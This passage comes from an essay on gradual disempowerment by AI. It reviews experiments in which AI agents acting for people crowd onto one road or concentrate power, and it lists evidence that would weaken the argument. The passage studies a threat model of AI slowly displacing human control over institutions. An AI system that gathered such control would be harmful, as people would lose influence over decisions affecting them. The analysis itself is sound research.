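The single agent did better than separate agents, but whoever ran such an agent in practice would have power over everyone who depended on it. Paliskara and colleagues also found ways to improve results while letting people keep their own agents. Adding a lead agent helped even when it could only give advice. In a simulated clinic, shared instructions about urgent patients raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

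Delegating can also leave the person who delegates worse off. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had AI agents choose between two roads. When the agents all received the same forecast about the others, they crowded onto one road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. In groups of 15 agents and five humans, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the humans 44, so a person who delegated the choice would have had a longer journey than one who didn't.

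Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that whether more sophisticated agents help or harm the group depends on how much resource capacity there is per agent. When there was too little, some individuals still gained a lot.

None of these experiments measured political influence, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether humans as a whole would lose it. They are some evidence against the idea that giving people agents would be enough to protect them. The other two possibilities could both be true, because people with good agents could gain at first while their success pushed everyone else to delegate more.

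### What would count against the argument

The case for gradual disempowerment rests mostly on reasoning about history and incentives. The gridworlds and shared budgets model small parts of the process. In real life, researchers have observed some of the early steps, including workers' falling share of income and people who regretted sending messages an AI had written. The crucial later step, in which an institution stops serving people because AI has replaced them, is still a prediction.

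The prediction is also hard to test, because Kulveit and colleagues expect the milder form of disempowerment to look like prosperity. Rising incomes and efficient public services would fit both their argument and Davidson's. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of new laws. These figures would measure how much people had handed over to AI, but not whether they could still get what they wanted or take the decisions back.

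Evidence from governments would be more informative. The comparison with oil states would look much weaker if a state came to rely mainly on taxes from AI and its policies still changed as often as before when ordinary voters wanted them to. It would weaken further if this held in countries whose democratic institutions, unlike Norway's, were young or fragile.

The claim about competition would be weaker if companies and public agencies regularly took decisions back from AI without falling behind their rivals. For example, a hospital might let AI set its staff rotas for three years, then return the job to its managers and still treat as many patients as before. Steady wages would also count against the argument, but only in jobs that AI could already do well for less money.

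Researchers could learn what unequal delegation adds by following people with and without capable agents through the same planning disputes, benefit claims or local elections. If people without agents still won as often after their neighbours began using them, there would be less reason to think that one person's agent reduces another's influence.
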